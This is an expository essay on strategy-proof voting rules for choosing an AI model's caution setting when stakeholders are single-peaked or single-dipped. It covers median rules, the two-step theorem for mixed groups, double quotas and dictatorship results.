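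If the developer asked each firm for its dip, the setting it likes least, and chose the end with the larger total distance from the dips, firms could gain by lying. In an example of theirs, adapted to the caution setting, two firms have dips at 33 and 75. The total distance is 108 at 0 and 92 at 100, so the developer picks 0. But the first firm prefers 100, and if it reports a dip of 17, the totals swap and the developer picks 100. A suitable lottery would raise the guarantee from a third to two thirds without rewarding lies, but few customers would accept chance as the reason for a model's caution.

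Strategy-proof rules do worse when the developer cares most about the worst-off stakeholder. Suppose one firm's worst value is 0 and another's is 100. A setting of 50 is 50 points from each firm's worst value, but a setting at either end gives one firm its worst value. Feigenbaum and Sethuraman prove that no strategy-proof rule without chance can guarantee the worst-off stakeholder any fixed share of what the best setting would provide. *Obnoxious Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2025) establishes the exact limits of such rules for a family of measures that includes both the total and the position of the worst-off.

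The developer has some control over how much the losers suffer, because it decides where the scale ends. If it judges that 0 is reckless and 100 makes the model useless, it can limit the scale to 20 to 80 before anyone votes. The result in a single-dipped group is always one of these limits, so choosing them deserves at least as much public discussion as the vote itself. The limits often make no difference in a single-peaked group, since the median usually lies well inside them.

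### Releasing two versions instead of a middle one

Basu Mallik and colleagues study rules that can choose more than one value. Letting stakeholders vote on a band of fixed width, say 20 points, doesn't help much. If they compare bands first by the value they like best in each, a strategy-proof rule that respects unanimous wishes can choose only the lowest or the highest band.

Choosing both ends is more promising. For a caution setting, this would mean releasing one model at 0 and another at 100. A firm that wants 0 would most like to have only the permissive model, then both, then only the cautious one. A firm that wants 100 has the reverse ranking. The developer can choose between these outcomes with two thresholds. With five firms, it might release only the permissive model if at most one firm wants 100, both if two or three do, and only the cautious model if at least four do. An extra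 vote for 100 can only move the outcome towards the cautious model, so nobody gains by lying. Basu Mallik and colleagues prove that any rule that is strategy-proof, treats everyone alike and includes only values that somebody ranks first must have this form.

The two-model outcome works as a compromise for firms like Firm A, which can pick the version that suits them and avoid the drawbacks of a middle value. It does less for stakeholders who care about what other people can get from a model, because everyone else could still use the permissive version.

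## When stakeholders are mixed and any value can be chosen

A real consultation would probably include both single-peaked and single-dipped stakeholders. In this example, two single-dipped firms join the five single-peaked stakeholders, whose peaks are at 20, 35, 50, 60 and 90. Firm A, whose invented costs were highest in the middle, likes 50 least and 0 best. Firm E likes 55 least and 100 best. Although 0 is further from 55 than 100 is, a single-dipped firm may rank values on opposite sides of its dip in any order. The developer asks all seven for their favourite value and takes the median.

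If everyone is honest, the reports are 0, 20, 35, 50, 60, 90 and 100, and the median is 50. Firm E most wants 100, but it can do better by reporting 0, the opposite end of the scale. The reports are then 0, 0, 20, 35, 50, 60 and 90, and the median is 35. The firm prefers 35 to 50 because both lie below its dip and 35 is further from it.

Firm A also has a reason to lie. Honest reporting gives 50, its worst value, and the firm can raise the median to 60 by reporting 100 instead of 0. If both firms lie this way, their reports swap and the result is 50 again.

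The five single-peaked stakeholders still have no reason to lie, because an honest report gets each of them as close to their peak as they can bring the result. Firm E can bring about any value from 35 to 50 and wants one end of that range, but its favourite value on the whole scale isn't enough to tell which end.

The developer could ask the firm directly to choose between the two middle peaks. This removes the firm's reason to lie, but it can give a single-peaked stakeholder one. Suppose a smaller group has four stakeholders with peaks at 20, 35, 50 and 90 and one firm with a dip at 45, and everyone judges values by distance. The firm chooses 35, which is 10 points from its dip, over 50, which is only 5 points away. But if the stakeholder who wants 50 reports 60, the firm chooses between 35 and 60 and takes 60, which is 15 points from its dip. The chosen value is then 10 points from that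 stakeholder's true peak instead of 15.

### The two-step theorem

In a 2024 paper in *Games and Economic Behavior*, Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues describe every rule that avoids both problems. They assume that the developer knows whether each stakeholder is single-peaked or single-dipped, but not where the peak or dip is or how the stakeholder ranks the other values. Each stakeholder may have any ranking of their known shape. They also assume that no stakeholder is indifferent between two values and that the rule doesn't use chance. The developer must know the shapes because the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem's conclusion holds again if every stakeholder could have either one.

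Under these assumptions, a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it works in two steps. In the first step, only the single-peaked stakeholders report, and each names their favourite value in the range. A generalised median rule turns these peaks into either one value, which is final, or two adjacent values. If there are two, the single-dipped stakeholders then each name their worst value in the range, and the rule uses the peaks and dips to choose between the two. In symbols:

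*result* = *m*(*p*), if *m*(*p*) is a single value

*result* = *v*(*p*, *d*), if *m*(*p*) is a pair of adjacent values

Here *p* stands for the reported peaks, *d* for the reported dips, *m* for the generalised median and *v* for a vote between the two values in the pair.

An ordinary median produces one number, so the scale needs an added position for each pair, between its two members. If the range is 0, 50 and 100, the extended scale runs 0, {0, 50}, 50, {50, 100}, 100. Stakeholders still report single values, but the developer can place phantom votes on pairs. If the median falls on one of those phantoms, both values go to the next step. Gallo shows that the first step takes this form in every strategy-proof rule that is type-anonymous, meaning that it treats all single-peaked stakeholders alike and all single-dipped stakeholders alike. This step uses one more phantom than there are single-peaked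 stakeholders. If a rule treats voters unequally, Moulin's formula still works, except that the designer may assign a group a pair instead of a number.

The developer cannot always use pairs. Every value in the range except the lowest and highest must go forward alone for some set of reported peaks. If enough single-peaked stakeholders want one of these values, they can therefore bring it about without the other stakeholders' support.

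In the second step, the developer lists, for each pair of values, the groups whose support is enough for the lower value to win. As in any vote between two values, extra supporters can never make the lower value lose. Single-peaked stakeholders can count here too, and the developer doesn't need to ask them anything more. Because no possible outcome lies between the two values, those whose peak is at or below the lower value prefer the lower one, and the rest prefer the higher one. Similarly, a firm whose dip, its worst possible outcome, is at or below the lower value prefers the higher one.

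Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues put two conditions on these lists. Together, they imply that if all the single-dipped stakeholders prefer the same value in the pair, that value must be chosen. If their unanimous preference could not affect the result, the peaks alone would have determined it, and only one value would have gone forward.

The theorem includes both of the simpler cases. If all stakeholders are single-peaked, there is never a second step, and the rules are the generalised medians. If all stakeholders are single-dipped, the first step has no reports to use, so it always produces the same value or the same pair of values. The result is then either fixed in advance or decided by a vote between those two values.

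### Why at most two adjacent values survive

Once the single-peaked stakeholders have reported, only the single-dipped stakeholders can change the result. They may hold any single-dipped ranking, so the same limit applies as for a group made up entirely of single-dipped stakeholders: under a strategy-proof rule, there can be at most two possible outcomes, because a third would give somebody a reason to lie.

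Two people with a peak at 50 may disagree about whether 25 is better than 100, and a rule could conceivably shortlist different pairs of values depending on such details. Much of the proof by Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues is devoted to showing that a strategy-proof rule can't do this, so the peaks alone determine which values are shortlisted.

The failed repair shows what goes wrong when the two surviving values are not adjacent. A single-peaked stakeholder reported 60 instead of 50, which replaced one of those values with a more extreme one that the firm found more attractive. This was possible because the rule could also choose values between and beyond those two.

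The general argument is short if one accepts an intermediate result. Suppose that 35 and 60 go forward for some set of peaks, although 50 is also in the range. The intermediate result is that the same pair would go forward if all the single-peaked stakeholders had peaks at 50. The outcome would then be 35 or 60, even though they all wanted 50. Since 50 is in the range, some combination of preferences leads to it. If the single-dipped stakeholders had their preferences from that combination, the single-peaked stakeholders could jointly report theirs from it and get 50, and every one of them would gain.

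That contradicts strategy-proofness only if a rule that no individual can manipulate is also one that no group can manipulate. This isn't true in general, but *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2010) identifies conditions on the possible preferences under which it holds for every rule. Mixed stakeholders meet one of these conditions when the shape of each stakeholder's preferences is known.

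### Why groups cannot gain by lying

We can also check directly that no group can manipulate a two-step rule. Suppose honest reports give a result of 50, and some stakeholders agree to misreport to get a higher value that they all prefer. The single-dipped members of the group take no part in the first step, and the single-peaked members must all have peaks above 50, so, as with the plain median, lying in that step can't raise the median.

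The group can now raise the result only by changing a second step in which 50 has beaten the next value up. But every member prefers that next value, so their honest reports already count against 50, and a false report could only help 50 win. The same argument in reverse applies to groups that want a lower result. Since an individual is a group of one, all two-step rules are strategy-proof.

This protection extends to alliances between stakeholders whose preferences have different shapes, such as a firm and a user who both want a higher setting. Under the theorem, no group can lie to get a setting that every member likes better, but a firm could still pay someone to accept a worse one.

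### Zero influence on a continuous scale

If the rule can choose any number from 0 to 100, no two values are adjacent, because there is always another value between them. The first step therefore always produces a single value, and the second step never takes place. The result is a generalised median of the peaks, and the single-dipped stakeholders, whom Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues call "totally irrelevant" in this case, have no influence.

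In the example, a developer using the plain median of the five peaks gets 50, whatever Firm A and Firm E report. Different phantoms would give a different number, but the firms' reports still wouldn't affect it.

If only one stakeholder is single-peaked, a strategy-proof rule that can choose any value on the scale must choose that person's peak. That makes the person a dictator, however many firms vote. If the peak were 50 and 500 firms all had dips at 50, the result would be 50, the worst value for every firm. Without that person, the firms could have voted between 0 and 100.

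Little changes if the developer uses whole numbers instead of a continuous scale. The rule can then give the firms a say, but they can only move the result by one point, such as from 50 to 51. In general, they can only move it from one value in the range to the next, so their influence depends on how far apart the developer has placed the possible values.

A range can also be continuous in one part and have gaps in another. In an example from Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues, rescaled to the caution setting, the rule can choose any value from 25 to 50, as well as 75 and 100. Single-dipped stakeholders have a say only when the choice is between the two values on either side of a gap. There are three single-peaked stakeholders. If at least two of them want 50 or less, the result is the second-lowest peak, whatever the single-dipped stakeholders prefer. If exactly one does, the choice narrows to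 50 and 75, and the single-dipped stakeholders help to choose between them.

On a continuous scale, giving a firm even a small say can give another stakeholder a reason to lie. Suppose the developer takes the median of the peaks and lets one firm move the setting 5 points up or down. If the median is 50, a firm whose dip is at 90 would move the setting down to 45. But if the stakeholder who wants exactly 50 reports 55 instead, the median rises to 55 and the firm moves the setting down to 50.

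### Whether it is fair to ask people whose answers cannot count

The objection to such a rule is that the developer asks Firm A and Firm E which setting would suit them least, then chooses a value that doesn't depend on their answers. In the example, four of the seven stakeholders (the two firms and the stakeholders with peaks at 20 and 35) prefer 35 to 50. The rule still chooses 50 because only two of the five single-peaked stakeholders want a lower value.

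The usual formal test of equal treatment doesn't detect the problem. Ordinary anonymity requires that the result stay the same if any two stakeholders swap preferences, but Gallo points out that some swaps are impossible if a single-peaked stakeholder can't hold a single-dipped preference. Type-anonymity therefore considers only swaps between two single-peaked stakeholders or two single-dipped ones. A rule that ignores every single-dipped stakeholder meets this condition because it treats them all the same way.

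A developer accused of choosing a rule biased against the firms has a good answer. When any value on a continuous scale can be chosen, any rule that took account of the dips would reward someone for lying in some situation, so no strategy-proof rule would have been fairer to the firms.

The reply assumes that the rule should be able to choose any value, but the developer decides this. If the range contains only 0 and 100, all seven stakeholders can vote and the rule is still strategy-proof. Feigenbaum and Sethuraman prove that the rule also guarantees mixed groups at least a third of the best possible total benefit when benefits depend on distance. A lottery that chooses the majority's end with probability 12/23, the other end with probability 8/23 and the midpoint with probability 3/23 raises the guarantee to 13/23.

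Giving the firms influence has a drawback, however. Suppose the stakeholder with a peak at 50 slightly prefers 100 to 0. Then 100 wins the vote between 0 and 100 by four votes to three, and Firm E's vote is decisive. But if the single-peaked stakeholders judge settings by distance from their peaks, those with peaks at 20, 35, 50 and 60 all prefer 50 to 100, so a majority of the seven stakeholders like the new setting less than the one it replaced. A range of several spaced-out settings is a less drastic way to give the firms a say, although it can leave out a value that everybody prefers to the one chosen.

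The developer might also question whether strategy-proofness is worth this much. The plain median of all seven reports isn't strategy-proof, but only the firms have a reason to lie. The median also gives the firms real influence, because their two reports can move the result anywhere from 35 to 60. A developer could accept this and let the firms report strategically, without assuming that their reports show what they want. If both firms report 0, the result is 35, which both prefer to 50, and neither can get a better result by changing only its own report.

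However, this outcome requires the firms to guess each other's reports correctly. If one reports 0 and the other 100, the result is 50, the worst value for Firm A and close to the worst for Firm E. The developer also learns very little about what the firms want. The arrangement might suit two large companies that can phone each other, but it would suit hundreds of small ones much less, especially if some have more time than others to study the rule.

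The reply also assumes that the developer knows only the shape of each stakeholder's preferences. A developer that knows more may have more strategy-proof rules to choose from. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness*, study single-peaked stakeholders who dislike a setting 10 points too high exactly as much as one 10 points too low. For these stakeholders, the strategy-proof rules include all the generalised medians and also some rules with jumps, which skip certain values. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues likewise find that additional rules can be strategy-proof in mixed groups when there are only a few possible settings and distance determines everyone's preferences.

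But such knowledge doesn't guarantee the firms a useful say. Feigenbaum and Sethuraman show that in a group made up only of single-dipped stakeholders, a strategy-proof rule that doesn't use chance can still choose at most two values, even if preferences depend only on distance. A developer would therefore need specific, accurate knowledge of its customers. If it excluded a ranking that some firm held, the rule might reward that firm for lying.

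The developer can also place the phantoms to take the firms' interests into account without asking about them. If it expects many firms to dislike the middle of the scale, it can put all four phantoms at 0, which makes the result the lowest peak, 20, or all four at 100, which makes it the highest, 90. Both firms prefer 20 to 50, but the stakeholders with peaks at 50, 60 and 90 would get a setting further from what they want. Choosing 20 over 50 means judging whose interests matter more, and strategy-proofness doesn't help with that. The developer would also be guessing what the firms prefer, since it must fix the phantoms before anyone reports.

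The theorem makes the firms' reported dips useless for choosing a number on a continuous scale. A developer who has settled on such a scale should therefore either not ask for them or say beforehand that they will not count, rather than let the firms believe that their answers affect the setting. The developer may still have good reasons to talk to the firms. They can explain how a middle setting hurts them, which is relevant to whether the model should have a single shared setting at all.

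But if what the firms say in these conversations affects the range or the phantoms, the conversations become part of the rule, and the theorem applies to the whole procedure. A firm that expected the developer to respond to complaints about the middle of the scale would have a reason to exaggerate them. It would still have that reason if the developer saved the answers for the next model's consultation and the firm expected to use that model too.

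## When stakeholders are mixed and the setting has five levels

Single-dipped stakeholders can influence a strategy-proof rule only where there are gaps between the values it can choose. A developer that wants to give them influence can therefore offer a few levels instead of a continuous scale. Suppose the caution setting can be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, and the developer consults five users with single-peaked preferences and three firms with single-dipped preferences. The developer knows which type of preference each stakeholder has and wants to treat all users alike and all firms alike.

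Gallo's (2026) working paper *Type-Anonymity and Strategy-Proofness* describes every strategy-proof rule that does this. Each rule starts by taking a median of the users' peaks and phantom votes, which are placed on levels or pairs of adjacent levels. If the median is a pair, the second-step vote has separate quotas for users and firms. The result depends only on how many stakeholders name each level, so the developer can publish those totals and let anyone check it.

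### Phantom votes on pairs

With five users there are six phantoms. In this example, the developer places one on the pair {0, 25}, two on {25, 50}, two on {50, 75} and one on {75, 100}. To find the median, the developer sorts the five peaks and six phantoms, placing each pair between its two levels, and takes the sixth of the eleven.

If the users' peaks are 25, 25, 50, 75 and 100, the list begins {0, 25}, 25, 25, {25, 50}, {25, 50}, 50. The sixth entry is 50, so the setting is 50 and the firms' reports make no difference. If the third user wants 25 instead of 50, the list begins {0, 25}, 25, 25, 25, {25, 50}, {25, 50}. The sixth entry is now a phantom on the pair {25, 50}, so the firms help to choose between those two values.

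The table shows the outcome of the first step for all possible peaks.

| Users' peaks | Outcome of the first step |
|---|---|
| All five at 0 | 0 or 25 |
| All five at 0 or 25, with at least one at 25 | 25 |
| Three or four at 25 or below | 25 or 50 |
| At most two at 25 or below, but at least three at 50 or below | 50 |
| One or two at 50 or below | 50 or 75 |
| All five at 75 or 100, with at least one at 75 | 75 |
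| All five at 100 | 75 or 100 |

Five users can have 3,125 combinations of peaks, and 1,922 of them lead to a second step. The developer controls how often this happens by placing the phantoms, because a pair can reach the second step only if there is a phantom on it. If the developer put three phantoms at 0 and three at 100, the result would always be the users' median peak, and the firms would have no say despite the gaps between levels.

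Gallo requires the lowest phantom to be at 0 or {0, 25} and the highest to be at 100 or {75, 100}. If the lowest were at 25, the sixth entry would be 25 even when all five users wanted 0, so the rule could never choose 0.

### The firms' vote, and what a lie would achieve

Suppose the users' peaks are 25, 25, 25, 75 and 100, so the choice is between 25 and 50. The firms' dips, or worst levels, are 25, 50 and 75, and 25 wins if at least two firms vote for it. The firm with its dip at 25 votes for 50. The other two vote for 25 because it is further from their dips, so the setting is 25. The developer can collect all eight reports at the same time, because a firm's dip determines its vote on every pair of adjacent levels.

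The three users who want 25 get their favourite setting. The users who want 75 and 100 would each prefer a higher setting, but neither can get one by changing their report. Whatever either of them reports, at least three peaks are at 25 or below, so the same pair goes forward and the same two firms choose 25.

The firm with its dip at 25 gets its worst level, but it already voted against 25, and a false report would only add a third vote for that level. The other two firms prefer 25 to 50, so changing their votes could only hurt them. The firm with its dip at 50 might like 100 best, but it cannot add 100 to the ballot by changing its report.

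When the users' peaks are 25, 25, 50, 75 and 100, the setting is 50. A user can change it by lying but can't benefit from doing so. If a user who wants 25 reports 75 instead, only two reported peaks are at 50 or below, and the choice is between 50 and 75. The firms with dips at 25 and 50 prefer 75, so the setting rises to 75. If the user who wants 75 reports 25, the choice is between 25 and 50, and the firms choose 25. In both cases, the false report moves the setting away from what the user wants.

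### Double quotas

In the example, only the firms' votes decide between the two levels, but users' votes can count in the second step too. For each pair, the developer sets one or more *double quotas*, each consisting of a number of users and a number of firms. The lower level wins if its supporters meet both numbers in at least one double quota. Otherwise, the higher level wins.

The choice between 25 and 50 arises only when three or four users have peaks at 25 or below, and these are the users who prefer 25. The double quota in the example requires three users and two firms, so the user requirement is always met. The developer could add a second double quota of four users and one firm. Then 25 would need two firms if three users supported it, but only one firm if four did.

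With both double quotas, 25 wins if at least five of the eight stakeholders prefer it, whatever the shape of their preferences. The developer can do the same for the choice between 50 and 75 by requiring 50 to have the support of either one user and three firms or two users and two firms. Then 75 wins only if at least five of the eight prefer it. This partly answers the complaint that strategy-proof rules ignore firms, since a firm's opinion counts as much as a user's in these two votes.

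The developer can't extend simple majority voting to the ends of the scale. The five users are a majority of the eight stakeholders, but even when they all want 0, at least one firm must also support it, because the firms must win any second-step vote in which they all agree. Under these phantoms, setting caution at 0 or 100 therefore takes the support of at least six stakeholders.

The number of firms a level needs must never rise as more users support it. Suppose level 25 needed two firms when three users supported it, but three firms when four did. If four users wanted 25 and only two firms agreed, the result would be 50. One of the four could then get 25 by reporting 75, because with three users in support, two firms would be enough.

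Gallo also warns against merging double quotas by taking the smallest number for each group. Merging "three users and two firms" with "four users and one firm" would give "three users and one firm", so 25 could win with only four supporters.

Even with the six phantoms fixed, these conditions still leave the developer 324 ways to set the quotas, and every resulting rule is strategy-proof. Each of the two pairs at the ends of the scale allows three choices, because the lower level may need one, two or three firms. Each of the two middle pairs allows six, because the developer sets one requirement for the smaller number of supporting users and another, no higher, for the larger number.

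### How far firms can move the setting

Since the firms can only switch the result between adjacent levels, the spacing of the levels limits their influence. With *k* evenly spaced levels from 0 to 100, the limit is

*largest change the firms can make* = 100 / (*k* − 1)

Firms acting together can move the setting by at most 100 points when it has two levels, 25 when it has five and 1 when it has 101, however many firms there are. The five users can move a five-level setting from one end of the scale to the other if the firms' preferences allow it.

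Adding levels can also mean that the firms have a say less often. With five users there are only six phantoms, so at most six pairs can go to a second step. That covers all four pairs in a five-level setting, but a setting with 101 levels has 100 pairs, and the developer would have to guess which six the users' median is likely to fall on.

Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues note that single-dipped stakeholders can't cause huge swings on their own. This is true if the levels are close together, but the developer can make a huge swing possible by leaving a large gap between two of them. With levels at 0, 10, 20 and 100, the firms might decide between 20 and 100. The developer could also leave a gap only in the part of the scale where it thinks the firms' concerns matter most.

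With only a few levels, a lone user also no longer has to be a dictator, as they do when the rule can choose any value on a continuous scale. In an example adapted from Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues, one user and one firm have to choose among 0, 50 and 100. If the user wants 0 or 50, that is the result. If the user wants 100, the firm chooses between 50 and 100. Neither is a dictator, and neither can gain by lying.

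The limit on the firms' influence assumes that they may have any single-dipped preferences. It can fail if the developer knows more about their preferences, as in another of the paper's examples. Suppose the levels are 20, 60 and 80, a firm's worst value is always one of these, and the firm prefers whichever of the other two is farther from it. A firm whose worst value is 60 must then prefer 20, which is 40 points away, to 80, which is 20 points away.

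The developer can therefore use the following rule with one user and one firm. If the firm's dip is at 60 or 80, the setting is 20. If the firm's dip is at 20, the user chooses between 60 and 80. Neither has a reason to lie. When the user wants 80, the firm's report can move the result from 80 to 20, a change of 60 points, although the largest gap between adjacent levels is 40. But if a firm with its dip at 60 could prefer 80 to 20, it would gain by reporting a dip at 20 when the user wants 80.

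### What the missing values cost

Suppose all five users have peaks at 30, all three firms have dips at 24, and everyone judges values by distance. Of the five levels, 25 is the best for every user and the worst for every firm. The users all report 25, so the first step chooses 25 and there is no second step. But everyone would prefer 30, because it is the users' peak and is 6 points from the firms' dips instead of 1.

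If the developer could have set caution at 30, this result is not Pareto efficient. Adding 30 to the list of levels would fix this case but not the general problem. If the users' peaks were at 27 instead, the new rule would still choose 25, and everyone would prefer 27. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues use the same idea to prove that a strategy-proof rule for mixed groups can't be efficient if its range includes a middle value but leaves out any feasible value. They put all the users' peaks at a missing value and arrange the firms' preferences so that the nearest available level is their worst.

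The developer can't avoid this by making an exception whenever everyone prefers a missing value. The exception would add that value to the range, and the theorem would also apply to the new rule.

But if the five levels are the only feasible ones, every strategy-proof rule that can choose each of them is efficient, because groups can't gain by lying. If all eight stakeholders preferred another level to the result, they could get it by jointly submitting false reports.

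Whether the example is efficient thus depends on which values the product can take, not on the votes. Some products, such as Google's adjustable content filters, offer only a few levels. But if a developer could train a model to any degree of caution and lists only five levels to keep the ballot simple, the ballot leaves out feasible values.

A range with only the two ends can also be efficient, but only under a strict condition. Suppose all five users have peaks at 30 and all three firms have dips at 0. In a simple majority vote between 0 and 100, the users choose 0 because it is closer to 30, and they win five to three. This result is inefficient because everyone would prefer 30, the users' favourite, to 0, the firms' worst value.

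Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues show that ruling out such results requires every combination of the users' peaks to lead to a second step. With five users, this means placing all six phantoms on the pair {0, 100}. At least one firm then always supports the winning end. That firm prefers the result to any other value, because a single-dipped stakeholder's favourite is always one of the ends.

This efficiency puts the users at a disadvantage. In the example, all three firms want 100, so the setting must be 100, although every user would rather have 0. If the firms agree, they get the setting they want no matter how many users oppose it, and if there is only one firm, it is a dictator.

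A developer that uses a continuous scale and requires a voting rule to be both strategy-proof and efficient therefore has two options. It can allow every value on the scale and ignore the firms, or allow only the two ends and let the firms overrule the users whenever the firms agree with each other. If it allows the two ends and only some of the values between them, the rule will be inefficient for some set of preferences.

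How much this matters depends on how far the chosen level can be from a value that everyone prefers, which is always less than 25 points with the five levels. If everyone preferred a value beyond the next level, all the users would also prefer that next level to the chosen one, and the first step would have moved the setting at least that far. The gap between levels therefore limits both the firms' influence and the size of any improvement the rule can miss. With eleven levels, both limits would fall from 25 points to 10.

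The failure also requires everyone to prefer the same missing value, which is unlikely in a large consultation, so it may be worth accepting to give the firms a say. But the formal definition of efficiency considers only unanimous preferences. If 999 of 1,000 stakeholders preferred 30 to 25, choosing 25 could still be efficient, though most people would object to it almost as strongly as if the preference were unanimous.

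The missing values can also create ties, since a user whose favourite value is 37.5 may like 25 and 50 equally. Gallo says it is unclear whether the two-step procedure still works when stakeholders are indifferent between levels. Under the five-level rule in the example, a user who likes 25 and 50 equally can't gain by reporting one instead of the other, but may be able to help an ally by choosing which to report, without making their own outcome worse.

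### Who chooses the levels

Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues describe designing a rule as a series of decisions by the planner, starting with the range. That choice can matter more than anything the stakeholders report. Suppose the five users have peaks at 30, 30, 30, 80 and 90, the three firms have dips at 10, 20 and 70, and everyone judges values by their distance from their own peak or dip. The table shows the results of three rules when everyone reports honestly.

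| Possible settings | How the rule chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any value from 0 to 100 | Median of the users' peaks | 30 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 | The two-step rule in the example, with two firm votes needed for the lower level | 50 |
| 0 and 100 | Vote among the three firms, with two votes needed for 0 | 100 |

With five levels, the users' favourites are 25, 25, 25, 75 and 100, so the choice is between 25 and 50. The two firms with dips at 10 and 20 choose 50, but they choose 100 when only the two ends are available.

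All three rules are strategy-proof, and in each of these cases there is no other value that everyone would prefer to the result. But the developer can move the setting by 70 points by choosing the range and its matching rule, while the three firms together can move it by at most 25 points under the five-level rule. A developer that wanted a very cautious model could hold a vote between only the two ends and still say truthfully that nobody had a reason to lie.

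Letting the stakeholders vote on the range first would not relieve the developer of this responsibility, because that vote, like the developer's conversations with the firms, would be part of the rule. If the options included the whole scale, the rule could choose any value, and somebody would have a reason to lie in some situation if the firms' votes on the range affected the setting. In the example, the firms with dips at 10 and 20 would want the range with only the two ends, because it gives them 100.

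The theorem does not determine the range, and choosing it means deciding how much the firms' wishes should count against the users'. The developer has to make this political choice or delegate it. It could appoint a separate council, much as Bachmann and colleagues suggest for setting voting weights, though council members with a stake in the result would have the same incentives. Whoever chooses the levels should do so before seeing any reports and should publish the reasons, including why any feasible values were left out.

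## When the developer does not know who has which shape

The two-step rules for mixed groups assume that the developer knows which stakeholders are single-peaked and which are single-dipped. If the developer has to ask, stakeholders can lie about that too.

Suppose the developer uses a continuous scale, takes the median of the single-peaked stakeholders' peaks and ignores everyone else. The peaks are at 20, 35, 50, 60 and 90, so the setting is 50. Firm E, whose dip is at 55, has no say if it reports that it is single-dipped. If it claims to be single-peaked with a peak at 0, the reported peaks become 0, 20, 35, 50, 60 and 90. The developer takes the lower of the two middle peaks, so the setting falls to 35, which Firm E prefers to 50.

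Taking the higher of the two middle reports only changes who can gain by misreporting. Firm A, whose dip (its worst value) is at 50, can claim a peak at 100 and get 60 instead of 50.

Single-peaked stakeholders can also have a reason to lie about their shape. Suppose five users and three firms vote on whether to set the parameter to 0 or 100. The majority wins unless the firms all agree, in which case their choice wins, which keeps the result efficient. The users all have peaks at 30, so they prefer 0 to 100, but the firms all want 100, so the setting is 100. If one user poses as a firm with a dip at 100, the declared firms no longer all agree, and 0 wins by five votes to three.

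### Why no other rule solves the problem

If any stakeholder may have any preference of either shape, every strategy-proof rule with more than two possible outcomes is dictatorial. The developer can still use a vote between two fixed values, as long as the vote treats firms and users alike, because the developer then only needs to know which of the two values each stakeholder prefers.

With three levels, this follows from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Of the six ways to rank 0, 50 and 100, the two with 50 first are single-peaked, the two with 50 last are single-dipped, and the two with 50 in the middle are both. Allowing both shapes therefore allows every ranking, which is the case the theorem covers.

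With five levels, the two shapes cover only 30 of the 120 rankings, so the result needs a separate proof. Berga and Serizawa (2000) came close to one in *Maximal domain for strategy-proof rules with one public good*. They start from a set of single-peaked preferences and ask how far they can enlarge it before every strategy-proof rule gives somebody a veto. The limit is the set of convex preferences, in which no value is worse than values on both sides of it. Firm A's ranking, which puts 50 last, is not convex. If every stakeholder might hold even that one additional ranking, every strategy-proof rule gives somebody a veto.

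Achuthankutty and Roy (2017), in *Dictatorship on Top-circular Domains*, prove a stronger conclusion, that one stakeholder is a dictator and doesn't merely have a veto, for any finite number of levels from three upwards. They have in mind facilities such as shopping malls and factories, which some residents want close by for the short journey and others want far away because of the traffic and pollution. For a five-level setting, their proof needs only ten of the 30 rankings. Eight are single-peaked, two for each pair of neighbouring levels. For the pair 25 and 50, for example, one ranking begins 25, 50 and the other begins 50, 25. The remaining two rankings are single-dipped, and one begins 0, 100 while the other begins 100, 0.

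Those last two rankings join the ends of the scale, so the five levels form a circle. *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Circle* likewise observes that if one bends the line into a circle, people who dislike the middle and prefer the extremes also have single-peaked preferences, with a peak somewhere around the ends. Unfortunately for the developer, the median requires the levels to be ordered along a line. On a circle, one can go from 25 to 75 through 50 or through 0 and 100, so 50 is not clearly between them.

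A developer might hope that stakeholders will tell only small lies, and settle for a rule that doesn't reward those. Panda, Pramanik and Saxena (2025), in *Local Strategy-Proofness and Dictatorship*, study this weaker requirement, under which nobody can gain by swapping two values that are next to each other in their ranking. Weakening the requirement helps for some sets of preferences. For example, if no two permitted rankings differ by a single such swap, every rule meets it. But in their example with four levels and twelve rankings drawn from both shapes, every rule that meets the weaker requirement and respects unanimous first choices is dictatorial.

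This is less surprising given how small a lie about shape can be. Suppose the levels are 0, 30, 60 and 100, and a firm ranks them 0, 30, 100, 60 from best to worst. The firm is single-dipped, with its dip at 60. If it reports its last two choices in reverse order, it looks single-peaked, with its peak at 0.

### If the developer knows where the peak or dip is

Other information can replace knowledge of the shapes. In *Strategy-proof location of public facilities* (Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz, 2018), the planner knows where each person lives and assumes that this is either their favourite location or their least favourite. The planner doesn't know which, or how they rank other places. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues describe the resulting rules as having two steps. The planner first asks each person whether they are single-peaked, and the answers leave at most two locations. If two remain, the planner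 asks everyone, whatever their shape, which one they prefer.

Here is one such rule for a caution setting. Suppose the current model is set at 50, and each of five stakeholders either likes that value best, having built products around it, or likes it least. The developer keeps 50 if at least three stakeholders say they like it best. Otherwise, all five vote for either 0 or 100. This rule has three possible outcomes and no dictator. Nobody gains by lying, because a truthful report can only move the decision on 50 in the direction the stakeholder wants. The second vote has to include everyone, because if only the single-dipped stakeholders took part, a single-peaked stakeholder who couldn't save 50 would pose as single-dipped to get a vote.

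The rule is also Pareto efficient, because the outcome is always some stakeholder's favourite. If 50 stays, at least one stakeholder likes it best. If an end wins, it has at least three votes, at most two of them from single-peaked stakeholders, so at least one single-dipped stakeholder likes that end best.

The rule works because every stakeholder ranks 50 either first or last among 0, 50 and 100. When all stakeholders were single-dipped and the developer tried to offer a third value, firms manipulated the vote by pretending that the middle value was an acceptable second choice. Here the developer knows that nobody ranks 50 second, so nobody can claim to.

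Slightly narrowing the set of possible preferences can make more rules strategy-proof because each ranking a stakeholder might hold adds conditions for the rule to meet. A person with that ranking must not gain by reporting a different one, and a person with a different ranking must not gain by reporting that one. With 30 possible rankings, there are 870 pairs of a true ranking and a false one to check for every combination of the other stakeholders' reports. Removing one ranking eliminates 58 of these pairs, so a rule that failed only on those 58 becomes strategy-proof.

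But which rankings are possible matters more than how many. If the developer knows that every peak or dip is at 50, twelve of the 30 rankings on a five-level scale remain, and the developer has a reasonable rule. Achuthankutty and Roy's set contains only ten rankings, yet it forces a dictatorship.

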